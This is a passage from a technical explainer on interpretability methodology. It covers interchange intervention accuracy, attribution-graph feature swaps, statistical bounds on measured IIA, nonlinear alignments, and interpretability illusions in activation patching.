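Lindsey and colleagues made this swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a second graph for the Oakland prompt and identified its California features. When they activated those features on the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so the result confirmed a prediction. The swap still differs from an interchange intervention in several ways.

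An interchange intervention sets features to their activations from the source run. If a Texas feature has activation 6 on the Dallas prompt and 0 on the Oakland prompt, and a California feature has 0 and 5, swapping Oakland's values into the Dallas run sets them to 0 and 5. Lindsey and colleagues suppress features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values. No input produces these negative values, so the alignment gives them no meaning. They also adjusted the strength of the features they added. Some swaps needed a larger injection, and in those cases the new features did not represent a US state. These swaps might have counted as failures at a fixed strength.

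Before the test begins, an alignment specifies where the state is, and it uses that location for every pair of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues used constrained patching, in which the researcher chooses the last layer of the edit. They consider effects on the model's answer the most important evidence, and IIA is also based on the answer. But choosing a layer separately for each swap gives the hypothesis extra chances to succeed. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and testing it on another.

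In an interchange intervention, everything after the swapped activations can respond, including attention patterns. Constrained patching, as Ameisen and colleagues describe it, freezes attention patterns. If the Dallas swaps followed that description, attention heads could not shift to other positions in response to the change to California, so the test gives little evidence about a mechanism that depends on such shifts.

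A few successful swaps are enough to show that a mechanism can occur, but IIA measures how often the explanation holds across a population of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and a biased sample, so those examples don't provide that average.

### From one graph to a family of graphs

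A single graph can't meet this standard, however accurate it is. It shows the function C mapping one input, Texas, to Austin, and many functions do that. One maps each state to its capital, another maps each state to the home of its flagship university (Austin for Texas, Berkeley for California), and a third maps every state to Austin.

Adding source prompts helps only partly. The local replacement model for the Dallas prompt can use feature values from other prompts to predict the whole first row of the table. All four swaps in that row succeed, so a researcher who studied only this prompt would report an accuracy of 100%. The other rows have different base prompts, with different attention patterns and errors, so each needs its own graph.

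A family of graphs would support a general claim about states and capitals if it met four conditions.

- One rule, fixed in advance, picks out the features, layers and token positions that represent the state on every prompt. Grouping each graph by hand doesn't provide this, and features can vary widely between similar prompts, as the twelve "during" prompts showed.
- Each state appears with several cities. Swapping the Texas of a Houston prompt into the Dallas prompt then tests whether the two patterns really are interchangeable.
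- The same high-level mechanism applies to every prompt, even though the edge weights depend on each prompt's attention patterns.
- Some prompts separate the state from the city. In the chain from city to state to capital, swapping the city gives the same final answer as swapping the state, so features that simply meant "Oakland" would pass every test in the table. On a prompt about the mayor of Dallas, swapping features for the state should leave the answer unchanged, while swapping features for the city should change it.

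Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built something close to such a family in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They made graphs for 100 prompts in Gemma 2 2B, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. GPT-5 mini described each feature and sorted the features into supernodes. It produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the right features were present but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features.

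Automatic grouping costs about five cents per capital-city graph, which makes large families of graphs affordable. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups were about as interpretable as the human ones. When the pipeline grouped the 50 most influential features, another language model picked out the feature that belonged to a described group 80.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for human groups. On a test with text samples, the automatic groups scored 81.7% and the human groups 81.8%.

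But these groups do not yet form an alignment. The pipeline ignores each feature's layer and token position, and it sets the granularity of the concepts separately for each prompt. GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the most likely answers, so it could infer a Texas group from those alone, without using the features. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism.

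Patel and colleagues also used a different kind of intervention, setting each intermediate group to zero or doubling it. Zeroing a group lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling the group raised it, both on prompts the model had answered correctly and on ones it had got wrong. This is evidence that the groups affect the answer, but neither operation replaces one state with another.

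*ADAG* (2026) uses the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of dictionary features, and traces them over a dataset of similar questions about capitals. Patel and colleagues say it clusters neurons by their attribution profiles. Neurons have an advantage here because they leave no reconstruction error. A rule that assigns neurons to variables across the whole dataset would be closer to an alignment than a separate grouping for each graph would be.

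Birardi and Paulo group features by their activations across a set of related prompts. But a literature search found no study that measured the IIA of an attribution graph directly.

### How many swaps are enough?

An IIA measured on a sample of swaps is an estimate, and researchers often report it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a statistical method for adding one. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance and draws them independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

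|measured IIA − true IIA| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Sixteen independent swaps would give a margin of 0.34, so a measured IIA of 81% would be compatible with a true value as low as 47%. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes 738 swaps. The invented table contains every swap among its four prompts, so its 81% is exact for those prompts, but the table isn't a random sample from which to estimate the IIA for other cities or wordings.

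The formula isn't valid if a researcher checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good. A *confidence sequence* is still valid in that case, because all its intervals together contain the true value with the stated probability. The simplest version allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) after n swaps, and these probabilities sum to δ. Its margin is wider, at 0.11 after 738 swaps instead of 0.05. Asiaee also uses a "betting" version that narrows faster when the results vary little, for example when nearly every swap succeeds.

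Asiaee tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits. Each abstraction kept some of the 512 units in a hidden layer, and each test swapped a random subset of the kept units between two images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, keeping the 256 units with the most variable activations gave an estimated IIA of 0.990. The betting method certified an IIA of at least 0.90 after 64 tests, while the simpler sequence needed 1,141. When the chance of a swap rose to 50%, the same abstraction's IIA fell to 0.689. An IIA should therefore be reported with the interventions used to measure it. For an attribution graph, swapping one feature of a supernode could give a very different score from swapping the whole supernode.

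The method also works for patching experiments without a high-level model. In the name task from earlier sections, restoring the normal activations of a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on a corrupted prompt recovered an estimated 97.2% of the normal behaviour. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 95% after 357 tests, while the simpler sequence could not do so within 2,000. Asiaee did not test attribution graphs.

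Researchers can find failures sooner by testing suspect swaps more often, and a weighted average of the results still estimates the original IIA. Suppose a type of swap makes up 1% of the intended population, but a researcher who has seen it fail raises it to 15.7% of the tests. Each result of that type then gets a weight of 0.01/0.157, or about 0.06.

The betting method's guarantees need a closer check. In simulations with 500 runs per setting, its intervals contained the true value between 93.0% and 100% of the time. Asiaee describes this as at or above the intended level, but 93.0% would be below that level if it was the 95% used in the main results.

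A researcher who tries 20 layer ranges and reports the best one has 20 chances of a lucky result, so this selection needs a separate correction. The simplest is to divide δ by 20. For 738 swaps fixed in advance, this raises the margin from 0.050 to 0.067. The same correction applies when the researcher tries several steering strengths or ways of grouping the features.

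## Does passing interchange tests establish a causal explanation?

Even an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% does not show that a network computes its answers the way the high-level model does. This is because the researcher chooses the alignment between the two, and a flexible enough alignment can itself perform the high-level model's computation.

### An alignment that supplies the missing step

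*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that almost any network passes interchange tests for almost any algorithm if the alignment can be any invertible function. Distributed alignment search allows only a rotation of the activations before it swaps coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't impose this limit.

Suppose a network has memorized the answers to four prompts. Its hidden layer has two neurons. One holds a serial number for the prompt and the other is always zero, and the output layer looks up the answer from the serial number. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented unless a source is named.)

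| Prompt | Serial number | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | 1 | Austin |
| Bird of the state containing Oakland | 2 | Quail |
| Bird of the state containing Dallas | 3 | Mockingbird |
| Capital of the state containing Oakland | 4 | Sacramento |

The high-level algorithm has one variable for the state and one for the question. If we swap the state from prompt 2 into prompt 1, the algorithm answers "Sacramento". The network never computes the state, but an alignment can supply it by translating 1 as (Texas, capital), 2 as (California, bird), 3 as (Texas, bird) and 4 as (California, capital). The swap then produces (California, capital), which translates back to 4, and the network answers "Sacramento". All 16 possible swaps of the state succeed.

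A rotation can't achieve this, because swapping one rotated coordinate between prompts 1 and 2 always gives a serial number between 1 and 2, which rules out 4.

The theorem rests on five assumptions.

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
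- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

Because different inputs have different activations, the alignment can identify the prompt, as the serial numbers do in the example. If a swap creates a combination that no prompt produces, the alignment can map it to any unused activation pattern that gives the required output. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, because a model's final vector has fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, but it seems to hold in practice.

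### Untrained networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find such alignments by training. They used reversible neural networks as flexible alignments and compared them with rotations.

One test used the task from the previous section that compares two pairs of objects. In a small trained network, IIA with rotations fell substantially at the third layer, which would normally suggest that the intermediate results are no longer present in a usable form. With flexible alignments, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. In a network with random weights, the most flexible alignment still reached an IIA above 80%.

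They also used the name task in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The two smallest models never learn the task, but flexible alignments could still match the algorithm to them, and could match it perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer alignment scored nearly 100% throughout training, while the score for rotations rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did and approached 100% only at the end.

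The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because their outputs don't match the algorithm's. For these models, the alignment must have learned part of the task. Rotations could also do this, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

However, flexible alignments did not always succeed. For an algorithm that copies the first object, IIA stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to an alignment network that was too small. When the training and test sentences of the name task contained different names, IIA on the test sentences was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect alignment exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned one will work on new inputs.

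### Why should the alignment be linear?

The obvious reply is to allow only linear alignments, but this restriction needs a justification. One argument is that the rest of the network can easily use a linearly encoded variable, because the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*) call a neuroscience version of this argument a decent heuristic. They also cite studies that used linear methods to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks, and they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But those studies assumed linearity, so they would probably have missed most nonlinear variables.

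Smaller networks do use nonlinear codes. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. If the first position has magnitude 1 and the second 0.1, the network stores "A B" as a + 0.1b and "A A" as 1.1a. Both symbols in "A A" lie on the same line, so no fixed direction holds only the second symbol.

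The linear restriction is therefore a hypothesis about how networks store information, and a test that relies on this hypothesis can't confirm it. Without the restriction, researchers have no principled way to weigh the alignment's complexity against its accuracy. The same problem arose earlier with classifiers called probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that it was never resolved. They recommend deciding case by case whether to assume linearity.

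A practical safeguard is to fit the same kind of alignment to an untrained copy of the network. An IIA of 95% is much stronger evidence for the explanation if the untrained copy scores 50% than if it scores 90%.

### Features are a fixed alignment

Attribution graphs are less exposed to this problem than distributed alignment search, which trains its rotation to make swaps succeed. A transcoder's training makes no reference to states or capitals, so its features can't be fitted to a hypothesis proposed later. A successful swap of these features is therefore stronger evidence than a successful swap along a direction trained for that purpose.

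Grouping features brings back some of the freedom to choose an alignment. A graph with 55 nodes has about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ possible groups, and a researcher who searched them for one that passes would be fitting an alignment. Researchers can avoid this if they choose groups by their labels before running any swaps, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Texas and California.

A fixed dictionary makes failures harder to interpret. If swapping the "state" features fails, the network may not represent the state, or it may represent it in a way that these features don't capture. For example, a variable stored as a magnitude, as in the recurrent networks, could be split among many features that each cover part of its range.

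### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

Linear alignments can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along a direction can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

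Unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant (zero on every input). Only h₃ transmits the input to the output. If we patch h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the output becomes 5, as it should.

Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves out h₃, has the same effect. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) in one run and (5, 0, 5) in the other. Moving the first run's activations to match the second along this direction adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The runs differ along this direction only because of the disconnected unit, h₁, but the patch changes the output by activating the dormant unit, h₂.

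Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and the name movers in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but contributes almost nothing to the task. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so changes along at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space can't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this MLP and one in the residual stream, then patched each between prompts that differ only in the order of the names. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. The patches were meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, and a value above 100% means that it did so on average.

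| Patch | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The effect in the MLP mostly depends on the disconnected part, and it vanishes when we patch the whole MLP. The effect in the residual stream passes both checks, although we can only approximate the disconnected part there, based on what three name mover heads read. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion and recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which every signal at a token position must pass through.

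### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions are normal in distributed representations. They point out that the check also rejects the good direction in the toy network. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

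This calculation depends on the choice of scale. Wu and colleagues expect the loss to be even larger if the vector is first rescaled to length 1, as in the original code. But patching along the rescaled vector gives an output of 5, the full effect, and so does patching along the rescaled connected part of (1, 1, 0). The toy network's output depends on only one hidden direction, so the connected parts are identical once rescaled, and the check can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer would swap the two directions' roles. The dispute therefore depends on the evidence from real models.

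Wu and colleagues consider the 4.2% a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right. They add that a patch can remove half of a preference without changing behaviour, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example starts from a very weak preference, but GPT-2 favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Removing 46.7% of that preference on the logit scale leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues consider this reduction substantial for a single component, because three such components together would change the answer.

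The objection to another experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction only has to satisfy a trivial high-level model that always returns the other prompt's answer. A meaningful test would train one direction on many facts and evaluate it on others.

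Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the patch separates two real signals in the MLP that normally cancel. The same argument would imply a cancelling pair in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate. They also found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

Transcoder features write to the residual stream, not to the MLP's neurons, so this exact problem can't occur, but error nodes could cause a similar one. Suppose an MLP contributes nothing to the "Austin" logit, but a Texas feature in its transcoder contributes 1.0 and the error node contributes −1.0. Removing the feature lowers the logit by 1.0, but only because it separates a cancelling pair that the transcoder introduced. The result would wrongly suggest that the MLP uses information about the state.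 Training penalizes such errors, so they should be uncommon on ordinary text, and patching the whole MLP output would expose them.

### When several explanations pass

Different explanations of one network can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation of small networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues found multiple circuits, interpretations and alignments that could all satisfy the field's criteria.

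Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers used tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control set, and ran an automated circuit search three times for each model and token set, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger, so the models seemed to process rare and common tokens differently.

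Each circuit also worked on the other bands, however. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that the models' internal representations were interchangeable between bands. Even repeated searches on the same band found different circuits. As a check that the tests could detect a real difference, small models were trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did separate the two mechanisms.

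They did not examine individual features, so the result doesn't carry over directly to attribution graphs. But it suggests that different edges in two pruned graphs are weak evidence of two mechanisms until someone tests each graph on the other's prompts. The test must also keep only the edges in the explanation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, the circuit's apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points.

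Having many explanations is less of a problem if they are versions of the same one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other, and it gives a method for estimating this equivalence for two models.

1. Make variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task.
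2. Check whether each model's representations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model.
3. Give a score of 1 if this happens half the time, as it would by chance, and 0 if it always happens.

They tested the score on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the name task, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

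The score measures similarity by how well a linear map can turn one model's representations into the other's, so it again depends on the linear assumption. It would also be a poor test of a replacement model, because training already makes the transcoders' outputs resemble the original's, whatever mechanism produces them.

### Control or prediction?

Philosophers debated an earlier version of Sutter's theorem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any program. David Chalmers and others replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. Sutter's result is stronger than Putnam and Searle's argument because it holds even when the mapping must meet causal requirements of this kind.

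Geiger and colleagues accept the result and still defend causal abstraction. They start from James Woodward's interventionism, the view that a causal explanation shows what makes a difference to an outcome and what would happen if things were different. An alignment that predicts every swap does both, however strange it is.

The test case is a circuit that checks whether two pairs of objects both match or both don't match. One unit, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. No other unit uses D₁. But we can define a new variable, B₂, that is true when D₁ and D₂ agree, which happens exactly when the second pair matches. Described in terms of D₁ and B₂, the circuit seems to check each pair and then compare the results. Changing D₁ while holding B₂ fixed means changing D₂ too, so the output changes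 as the two-step algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that this circuit implements the two-step algorithm, but they argue that such a claim can be true without being a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do on new inputs or after further training. If a child uses the two-step algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces, and can tell up from down, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. An alignment that does not reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect this. They cite one study in which causal variables found with linear alignments helped predict a language model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

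Others think prediction is the real test. On a view that Geiger and colleagues associate with Nicholas Shea, we may say that a system represents something only if the representation is central to how the system generalizes. The two-step description of the circuit would then be unjustified as well as unhelpful. Sutter and colleagues' experiment favours this stricter view, because the alignment passed the ordinary test but had low IIA on new names.

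Prediction can't replace intervention, though. Wu and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 XL in which neurons that correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on the model's answers. Such neurons might predict those answers on new inputs without helping to cause them.

The explanation with the highest IIA is not always the best one either. In the previous section's invented table, three of the 16 swaps fail, all involving Illinois. A high-level model that listed these failures as exceptions would score 100% instead of 81%, but the failures would no longer count as errors, and the list would not help predict the result for another city. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simpler, less accurate model may explain more.

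The most demanding test combines the two standards by running interventions on inputs that weren't used to choose the alignment. For the Dallas graph, these could include prompts that ask a different question. If the Texas features represent the state, replacing them with the California features on a prompt about the state's largest city should change the answer from Houston to Los Angeles.
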